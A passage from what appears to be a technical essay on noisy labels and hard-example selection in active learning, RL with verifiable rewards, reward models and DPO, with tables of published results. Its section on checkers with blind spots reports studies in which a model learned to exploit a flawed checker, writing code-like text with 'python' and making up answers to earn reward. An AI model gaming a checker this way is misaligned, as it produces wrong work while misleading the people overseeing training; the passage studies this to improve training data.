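3. Drop every candidate whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. Continue until the candidates disagree on at most half as many cases as before, then start a new round.

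Researchers call such algorithms disagreement-based, referring to disagreement among the candidates before anyone sees a label. When all the remaining candidates agree on a case, its label can't help choose between them, so the algorithm can safely skip it. The algorithm drops a candidate only on statistical evidence from many labels, so a single wrong label can't eliminate the best candidate. Balcan and colleagues proved that A² never needs many more labels than random sampling. For thresholds, it still needs exponentially fewer as long as the noise rate is small enough compared with the target error.

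How many labels active learning saves on other problems depends largely on the disagreement coefficient. For any fraction r, consider the set of candidates that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of cases. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of the fraction of cases on which any candidates in this set disagree, divided by r. For thresholds it is 2, because a cutoff can be off by r in either direction, so the candidates disagree on a fraction 2r of cases.

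The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose the best rule for judging tax answers accepts all of them, and each of 100 rival rules rejects the answers to a different narrow kind of question that makes up 1% of questions. Each rival differs from the best rule on only 1% of cases, but together their exceptions cover every question, so the coefficient is 100. The learner then has to ask about every kind of question, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

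Let ν be the best achievable error, meaning how often the best candidate conflicts with the given labels, and let ε be the excess error that the learner will accept. For a related algorithm, Dasgupta gives a bound on the number of labels proportional to

θ(d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

where θ is the disagreement coefficient and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of candidates is. The first term is small. The second grows with the square of 1/ε, just as the cost of random labelling does.

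### How much any active learner can save

No algorithm can avoid that second term. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for any class of candidates there are distributions on which every active learner needs on the order of (ν/ε)² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened this to dν²/ε². The corresponding lower bound for random labelling is dν/ε², so on these distributions active learning saves a factor of about 1/ν. Per unit of VC dimension, and ignoring constants, the bounds are:

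| Best achievable error ν | Excess error ε | Active learning | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |

The proof works with a simple set of cases and needs no cunning adversary. Most of the probability is on one easy case whose label is always the same. The rest is spread over d − 1 rare cases whose labels are close to coin flips. With ν = 10% and ε = 1%, the rare cases make up 24% of the total, and the more common label on each appears about 58% of the time. Identifying that label takes on the order of 144 answers per case, however the learner chooses its questions. The learner's choice only spares it from labelling the easy case repeatedly. This setup describes an overseer's position fairly well if most questions are routine and the reviewers are nearly split on the others.

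For years, researchers read these results pessimistically. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that active learning cannot, in general, do much better than random labelling when the noise is arbitrary. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, has since proved that, for every class of candidates, active learning can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor proportional to 1/ν. The disagreement coefficient no longer appears in the main term. At ν = 10% the reduction is about tenfold, up to constants, and it doesn't grow as the target becomes stricter.

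Experiments with a simpler method fit this pattern. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error* (2018) compared uncertainty sampling, which asks about the cases where the model is least confident, with random labelling on 21 datasets, using logistic regression. The number of labels saved had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error that the model reached on the full dataset. Active learning therefore tends to help least where the labels are noisy or the model fits them badly.

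### Why asking only about uncertain cases can fail for good

Uncertainty sampling has another weakness, which more labels cannot fix. Dasgupta illustrates it with four groups of cases along a line and a learner that has to choose a single threshold:

| Group, from left to right | Share of cases | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | All negative |
| B | 5% | All positive |
| C | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
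| D | 45% | All positive |

If the learner starts with five random labels, there is a 59% chance that they all come from A and D. The first threshold then falls about halfway between these two groups, inside C. The learner always requests the label of the case nearest its threshold, and every case it picks is in C. It ends up with a threshold in the middle of C and gets all of B wrong, an error of 5%. A threshold between A and B would have an error of 2.5%, but the learner never finds it because it is confident about B and never requests labels there. A tax company that sends only uncertain answers to its reviewers can miss a confident mistake in the same way.

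Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this by making the selection random. The algorithm sends each case to the overseer for a label with probability p, which is higher where the remaining candidates differ more. It then gives each labelled example a weight of 1/p in training. A case with p = 0.1 gets a label one time in ten and then counts ten times, so on average it counts once, as it would if the overseer had labelled everything. As long as p never falls below some fixed positive number, the learner approaches the best candidate in its class, whatever the noise. In Dasgupta's example, it would keep sampling B and eventually move the threshold.

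Importance weighting also corrects for the effect of selection on the share of wrong labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 tax questions, reviewers are wrong on 2% of the 800 routine questions and 30% of the 200 difficult ones. If the learner requests labels for every difficult question and one in ten routine ones, it gets 280 labels instead of 1,000, and on average 22% of them are wrong. Counting each routine label ten times brings the wrong labels' share of the total weight down to 7.6%, the same as in the full set.

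The weights make the result depend more on chance, because each wrong label on a routine question now counts ten times. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the general guarantee allows for up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, although Beygelzimer and colleagues prove much better bounds when the algorithm sets the probabilities carefully. The weights also cancel any extra emphasis on difficult questions, which is a drawback if that emphasis was intended, and 30% of the labels on those questions are still wrong.

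In practice the savings are moderate. On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5, the method did about as well as full labelling with less than a third of the labels. A simpler version based on decision trees gave these results on five standard datasets:

| Dataset | Share of labels used | Error | Error with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| spambase | 44% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
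| pima | 68% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| yeast | 82% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives comparable guarantees for a version that does not have to keep track of which candidates remain.

### Questions that models could not learn

Correct labels do not guarantee that active learning will help. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, ranging from about 4,000 questions about food to 900,000 computer-generated questions. Each model started with 5% to 50% of the labels. The active learning method then chose further batches, each a tenth of the pool, and the researchers retrained the model after every batch. The labels came from the existing datasets,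 not from new reviewers.

Almost none of the methods beat random selection, and some did worse. To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues tracked a model's confidence in the correct answer to each training question during training. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. The active learners selected many of these questions early on and turned to easier ones only when few of them were left.

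Karamcheti and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen hard questions from each of the two largest datasets, and all of them fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car. Others needed outside knowledge, several steps of reasoning, or a guess at what the question meant, as with "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. The researchers call such groups collective outliers. An active learner keeps selecting these questions because the model is unsure about them, although the answers do not improve the model.

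Removing the hardest half of the pool made active learning two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the failure. It isn't a remedy, because the researchers needed labels for the whole pool to decide what to remove.

Karamcheti and colleagues argue that wrong labels are too rare in these datasets to explain so many hard questions. They are probably right about plain mistakes, but ambiguity is harder to rule out because the official answer in VQA v2, one of the four datasets, often lacks majority support among the annotators. Questions that need reading or outside knowledge are hard because of the model's limits, and a more capable model could learn from many of the labels wasted on them.

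## From boosting to neural networks: the argument premise by premise

Boosting theory is about weighted votes of simple classifiers, and a language model is a very different kind of learner. The warning about hard cases carries over to it only if four premises hold:

1. Some verdicts on hard cases are wrong.
2. Selecting hard cases raises the share of wrong verdicts in the training data.
3. The network learns the wrong verdicts.
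4. Learning them damages its answers on other cases.

If all four premises hold, and the damage outweighs what the model learns from the correct verdicts, concentrating on hard cases makes the model worse. The first two premises are about labels, so they depend little on the kind of model. The arithmetic of disagreements and Guo's relabelled images support both, although each overseer's own numbers still need to be measured. The other two premises depend on how neural networks learn.

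### Whether networks learn wrong labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after giving every picture a random label. The networks matched essentially all of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. On ImageNet, a network matched 95% of about a million random labels. Each picture kept the same label on every pass through the data, and the networks began to fit the labels after several passes.

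Networks learn some examples faster than others, though. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. On real data, the network consistently got some examples right and others wrong across runs. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise exceptions later. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the network fit less noise without hurting accuracy on real data.

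Scattered errors may therefore do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and still got over 90% accuracy. Each digit receives about 10 of the 100 random labels, and the clean label brings the correct digit's total to about 11. The correct label is therefore still the most common, and a network with enough data can learn it.

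*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for certain networks when every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and unlimited data, these networks tolerate any noise rate below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At that rate, the right label is no longer more common than each wrong one.

These are fairly old results about image classifiers, and they leave out two things that matter for oversight. One is consistent error. If the tax reviewers apply last year's rule to nearly every question it used to cover, the wrong answer is the most common label on those questions. The error also follows a simple pattern across many examples, so the network would probably learn it early, and stopping training early would not help.

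The other is repeated training on a selected subset. Suppose the tax company has 10,000 verdicts, includes 500 flagged ones ten times each in the training data, and trains for three passes. The network then trains on each flagged verdict 30 times and each of the others three times, so it has far more opportunity to memorise the flagged ones. If the company trains only on the flagged verdicts, it also loses the correct verdicts on similar questions, which could have counteracted a wrong one.

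### Example weights in long training

Giving an example more weight can have only a temporary effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting examples changed a network's predictions early in training, but that the effect faded with further passes through the data if the network could fit all of it.

The logistic loss shows why this can happen. For an example with a large margin z, the gradient is roughly exp(−z). Multiplying it by a weight of 10 gives exp(−(z − 2.3)), so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3. The margins keep growing after the network fits every label, so a difference of 2.3 matters less and less. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not.

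This is only mildly reassuring. In long training, extra weight on a wrong verdict may add little harm, but only because the network learns the verdict at normal weight too. Extra weight on real failures also loses its effect. Developers often fine-tune language models for just a few passes over the data, and the weights probably still matter at that stage.

### Whether wrong labels damage other answers

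Long and Servedio's booster fails because its linear model is too inflexible, as Mansour and colleagues argue. A network has many more parameters, so it could in principle learn a wrong verdict as an isolated exception.

Arpit and colleagues found some support for this on MNIST, where larger networks did better when part of the data was noise. They suggested that the spare capacity let the network fit the noise without disturbing what it had learned from real examples. But with random labels on CIFAR-10, network size made no clear difference. Memorising exceptions can also be useful. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) cites work suggesting that many training examples have features that occur only once, so a network has to memorise those examples to predict them correctly.

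But label errors normally do some damage. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the error on new pictures rose steadily, probably in part because fewer correct labels remained.

Researchers have built training methods on opposite assumptions about high-loss examples. Several methods give them more weight:

- Focal loss, from Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), multiplies an example's loss by a factor such as (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the label. A label with a probability of 90% keeps 1% of its loss, and one with a probability of 10% keeps 81%.
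- *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes.
- Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the part of the data where the model does worst, for example the fifth of examples with the highest loss.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) does the reverse. It trains two networks, each of which selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. The examples it leaves out are largely the ones that the other methods emphasise. *Co-teaching* was tested on data with many artificial label errors, whereas *Just Train Twice* was meant for rare groups that a model gets wrong, so each could succeed on its own kind of data.

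*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that distributionally robust optimisation performed poorly and was unstable on large real datasets, partly because of outliers, including wrong labels. Training on the worst fifth of examples has a concentration factor of 5, so by the SmoothBoost bound, if 10% of labels are wrong, they can take up half the training weight.

DORO discards a small fraction of the highest-loss examples before applying the robust method to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability in the paper's experiments. However, like RobustBoost, it may discard real but unusual failures.

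### Using a second model to separate hard from mislabelled

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to keep the useful hard cases. The method trains a second model on separate labelled data and computes each example's reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus the second model's loss. A label that the second model predicts well is learnable from other data, while one that it also predicts badly may be wrong or impossible to predict.

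Suppose the tax model gives a probability of 5% to the reviewer's verdict on several questions. Its loss on each is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, so loss alone cannot rank them. The second model might separate them like this:

| Question | Second model's probability for the verdict | Second model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move abroad, correct verdict | 60% | 0.51 | 2.49 |
| Routine question, reviewer clicked the wrong button | 4% | 3.22 | −0.22 |

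Training would concentrate on the first question and skip the second. On Clothing-1M, a large set of web photographs with many wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues needed 18 times fewer training steps than with uniform selection and reached 2% higher final accuracy.

The method can fail in two ways. If the second model learned from reviewers who also used last year's rules, it might give an outdated verdict a probability of 70%. The reducible loss would then be 2.64, and the error would rank above the real failure. If the second model has never seen a question about moving abroad, it might give the correct verdict a probability of only 5%. The reducible loss would then be zero, and training would skip a case that should be included. The tax company would therefore want the second model's labels to come from different reviewers and to include the rare kinds of questions.

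### Reinforcement learning on hard prompts

Much recent work on language models uses reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For a group of eight, the advantages are:

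| Responses that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Unlike AdaBoost, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every response fails. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) suggests that this built-in filter for medium-difficulty prompts explains much of why reinforcement learning generalizes better than training on fixed answers. A wrong answer key that no response matches wastes computing time but doesn't train the model toward the error. If only one response to a hard prompt passes, however, it gets a large advantage. When the checker has passed that response by mistake, training strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

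Hard prompts can be very useful when the checker is reliable. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on a tenth of the available prompts, chosen in different ways. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth.

The comparison with a random tenth is more informative, and the hardest prompts led it by only 1 to 5 points. The lead was 4 to 15 points on a task about tracking objects through a series of swaps. The answers follow mechanically from the swaps, so label errors are probably rare. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on a harder competition, but the gain from 33% to 40% was one extra problem out of 15.

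*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that adding harder prompts nearly always helped as long as the model sometimes solved them. Training on prompts it persistently failed to solve gave unstable results across models and benchmarks.

Telling these groups apart also takes many attempts, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) treats the number of attempts as a deliberate choice. A prompt that looks unsolvable after five attempts may be only moderately hard. If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, it fails all five attempts 59% of the time, all eight 43%, and all 32 only 3%.

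### Wrong answer keys

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label misleads the model only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels "active" and other wrong labels "inactive". Inactive labels can still lower performance. With 800 training problems, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% when 10% of the labels were inactive errors and 36.1% when half were.

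This distinction helps explain some results that seem to conflict. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good performance when 60% of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels came from randomly changing the numbers in the answers, so the model probably gave few of those wrong answers itself.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used the model's own mistakes as labels. They found that 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made training on errors look safer than it was. After removing these correct labels, they measured an accuracy loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%.

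The model trained entirely on wrong labels received much more reward than the one trained on correct labels, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to give. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. This is direct evidence that learning wrong verdicts can damage other answers, although the noise rate was extreme.

Low noise rates seem to do much less harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most frequent wrong answers as labels, and found that performance stayed close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. But hard-case selection can turn a low noise rate into a high one.

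Human errors substantially reduced model accuracy in a test on database queries. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of 600 questions from a standard dataset. Five models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original versions than when trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for label noise did not reliably help.

Yang and colleagues had more success changing the labels during training. Early on, their model improved on mislabelled problems almost as fast as on clean ones, because what it learned from the clean ones carried over. They therefore replaced a label with the model's most common answer when that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same for some time. When half the labels were inactive errors, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method would not fix a mistake the model makes consistently, and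 could replace a correct label with that mistake.

### Checkers with blind spots

A checker can also misjudge responses when its answer key is right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises such a checker by J, the fraction of correct responses it accepts minus the fraction of wrong responses it accepts. If the errors are random, the expected reward for a correct response exceeds that for a wrong one by J. Learning slows as J falls towards zero, and when J is negative, wrong responses have the higher expected reward.

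J may be much lower on hard prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a checker that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. If it also accepted 10% of wrong responses regardless of difficulty, J would be 0.89 on the easy problems and 0.41 on the hard ones. Training only on the hard problems would then get less than half the signal from each judgement, even without selecting by disagreement.

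When the errors follow a pattern, J can be a poor guide. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a checker that made deliberate mistakes. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text and make up the result. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

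When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly had sound reasoning, so rewarding them did less damage. Egashira and colleagues tested other phrases and found that the outcome depended largely on how often the model used the phrase at the start and whether responses containing it tended to be correct.

False rejections were much less harmful. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. An overseer's rare false approvals can therefore be more dangerous than its common false rejections if the model can reproduce what caused the approvals.

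These errors were planted, and ordinary ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies mistakes in existing software tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which such tests raised the training reward by approving wrong programs, but accuracy on new problems did not change.

### A test with real coding tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest test of the whole argument. It audits SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks in which a model reads a description of a software problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix earns a reward. Two AI systems looked for tests that rejected correct fixes, and counted an error only if they could write a reasonable fix that the tests rejected when run.

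Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Choosing the hardest tasks would therefore mostly select faulty ones, which supports the first two premises in a realistic setting. In a blind check, two of the researchers both agreed with 33 of 45 flagged errors, so the verdicts aren't perfect, but the same contrast appeared in human labels from an earlier project.

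Most of the faulty tasks that the model never solved had no effect on training, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every response to a task fails. These tasks made up 11.1% of the groups of responses but only 0.9% of the groups that changed the model. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups that changed the model. One of these tasks was to add a warning message, and the hidden test required the original programmers' exact wording, so training rewarded responses for matching wording that the task didn't specify.

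The researchers then trained the model on 512 original tasks, on the same number after replacing the unsolved ones with tasks it sometimes solved, and on 512 audited tasks of about the same difficulty as the originals. The average scores on two coding benchmarks were:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
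| Original, without unsolved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Removing the unsolved tasks gave no overall gain over the original set, because it left in the faulty tasks that were affecting training. The audit removed many of those faulty tasks and kept hard tasks that had sound tests, including some that the model learned to solve. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of removing faulty tasks from the benefit of keeping hard ones. It also covers only one small model, with three runs for each set of tasks, and the runs' scores overlapped on each benchmark.

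Scores during training give some evidence that the faulty tasks also hurt performance on other tasks. On a separate set of 100 tasks, models trained on the original data reached 52.5% after 30 steps, then fell to 48.0% by step 80. Models trained on the audited data finished at 53.0%.

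## Reward models trained on close or difficult preference pairs

Tests can check code, but no program can decide which of two answers explains a tax rule more clearly. For judgements like this, developers train reward models on preference pairs. The hard cases are pairs in which the two responses are about equally good, or which the model and the overseer rank differently.

### How the Bradley–Terry loss weights each pair

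Let d be the reward model's score for the response the overseer chose, minus its score for the other one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the overseer's choice a probability of σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and training minimises the loss

−ln σ(d) = ln(1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic penalty that LogitBoost uses, with d as the margin. The slope of the loss, whose size is σ(−d), determines how strongly a pair affects the scores. The size is 0.982 when the model ranks a pair against the label by 4 (d = −4) and 0.018 when it ranks a pair with the label by 4 (d = 4), a ratio of about 55 to one. Under AdaBoost's exponential penalty, the ratio would be about 3,000 to one.

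Reward-model training leans towards apparent mistakes mostly because the other pairs fade. If all scores start equal, every pair starts with a pull of 0.5, and no pair can exceed 1, but pairs that the model ranks with the label drop towards zero. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random, and the model gives the better response the same lead in every pair:

| Lead of the better response | Pull of a right label | Pull of a wrong label | Wrong labels' share of the total pull |
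|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 86% |

At a lead of 2.2, the effects of the right and wrong labels cancel out, and the lead stops growing if the model treats all pairs alike. The model then gives the better response a 90% chance of being chosen, which is how often the overseers choose it. Random errors shrink the scores but do not reverse the ranking. But if the developers then collect the pairs where the model disagrees with the label, every label they collect is wrong.

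*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same shrinkage in real reward models. As the share of randomly flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but accuracy held up fairly well on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated ratings, flipping 30% of the labels made the predicted probabilities more accurate, presumably because the model had been overconfident.

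Some reward models put a linear scoring head on fixed features, such as the hidden states of a frozen language model. The score gap between two responses is then a weighted sum of feature differences, which is close to the setting of Long and Servedio's worst-case theorem. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a similar reward model from linear classifiers on each layer's hidden states, but kept updating it as the language model changed. The theorem does not cover fully trained networks, which are far more flexible. The main danger with these is that they memorise wrong labels.

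### How noisy preference labels are

By dataset, the Cleanlab estimates from Pan and colleagues are:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the errors in its pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports about 161,000 training pairs in that dataset, so 321,600 samples is almost exactly two per pair. Pan and colleagues use reward models that score one response at a time. A good answer that lost to a better one would be labeled "rejected", and a model that scores it alone may well rate it as good, even though the annotator made no mistake.

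Relabelling a random sample gives a more direct estimate of the noise rate. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests having experts or a stronger model relabel 5% of the data. For 60,000 pairs, that means 3,000 new labels, enough to measure a noise rate of 10% to within about one percentage point, provided the new labels are accurate.

An average error rate reveals little about close pairs, where errors are probably most common. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, overseers pick the worse response 5% of the time when the true scores differ by 3, but almost half the time near a tie. This resembles the case that Castro and Nowak considered most likely in practice, in which the labeller's advantage over guessing falls steadily to zero as examples approach the boundary.

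Pan and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that complex or ambiguous prompts also produce more disagreement. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about pairs in *RLTHF*. They had a language model label two datasets, trained a reward model on those labels, and compared the labels with human preferences. The lower the reward model scored the response the label preferred, relative to the other response, the less often the label agreed with people.

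Annotators also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at cases where one annotator scored responses to two similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more in over half of these cases. In the PluriHarms dataset, the share was about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

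Noise on close pairs may do little harm if those pairs get no extra weight. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparisons whose labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so errors were most likely on close pairs. Although 33.6% of the labels were wrong, reward still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit. The theory does require more comparisons when labels are noisy.

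### Dropping the hardest pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β ln(p/p₀), where p is the response's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between the two responses' scores, so a pair's pull has the same formula as it does for a reward model.

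In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hardest pairs help DPO. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half and recorded its loss on the other. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. Models tended to learn pairs with a higher held-out loss later (correlation 0.92 to 0.93), and the order of learning was similar across 40 runs with different models and training data.

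Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the preference pairs. This held for both UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset with cleaner labels. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since showing the easy ones in order of difficulty made little difference.

Gao and colleagues call the resulting method Selective DPO. For the main comparison, it kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo:

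| Method | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues report raw gains of 9–16%. The gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points in the length-controlled rates, which correct for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. Some of the raw improvement probably comes from length, and they acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

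They attribute the result to the models' limited capacity, arguing that the hardest pairs require distinctions a small model cannot learn. To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also did somewhat better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model, which is expected if difficulty depends partly on the model.

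Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, though. As models improve, more of the correctly labelled pairs become easy for them, while the mislabelled ones stay hard. The best share of pairs to keep would then rise with model size and level off at the share that is correctly labelled.

### Whether the hard pairs had wrong labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether label noise caused the drop in performance by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7k and training Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause.

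The test is much weaker than it looks, because flipping also turns right labels into wrong ones. It lowers the noise rate only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong to begin with. If every label on the easier 60% is right, the numbers are:

| Wrong labels among the hardest 40% | Wrong labels overall, before flipping | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 36% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% |
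| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 30% | 10% |

If a quarter of the labels on the hardest pairs were wrong, those errors could do real damage, but flipping every label would make three quarters of them wrong. The result therefore shows only that wrong labels are probably not a clear majority of the hardest pairs. Few people would have expected such a majority on the cleaner of the two datasets. Flipping also cannot help when two responses are nearly tied, because neither label carries much information.

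The second row of the AlpacaEval table shows a more selective flip, which is better evidence. Gao and colleagues used UltraFeedback, where earlier work had found mislabelled pairs, and flipped only the labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, identified as wrong. Win rates rose by less than one point. ArmoRM may share some of the original labeller's errors, but correcting obvious mistakes should have helped more if they were the main problem.

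Cleanlab's estimate for UltraFeedback supports the same conclusion. Even if all of the 6.1% of labels that it flagged were wrong and belonged to the half that Selective DPO discards, only about 12% of the discarded labels would be wrong. Gao and colleagues are therefore probably right that plain errors are not the main cause, at least on UltraFeedback, but their flip test is weak evidence for this. Near ties are a plausible alternative explanation to both wrong labels and limited capacity. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two responses' ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs in each dataset.

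### Training differently on close pairs

Pang and colleagues first confirmed that DPO produces worse models as the ratings of the two responses in a pair get closer. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in rating and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each.

One likely reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and the rejected response by 30, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen response. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it seems to be most common when the two responses are similar.

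Pang and colleagues therefore use DPO for the clearer pairs and then switch to supervised fine-tuning for the closest ones, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. This should also reduce the harm from labelling errors. If the overseer picks the slightly worse of two good answers, the model still learns to imitate a good answer, whereas DPO would push it away from the better one.

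On AlpacaEval 2, the results for Llama-3-8B depended heavily on how many pairs received this treatment:

| Pairs moved to supervised fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO on all pairs) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Ratings less than 0.5 apart | 14.4% | 36.7% |
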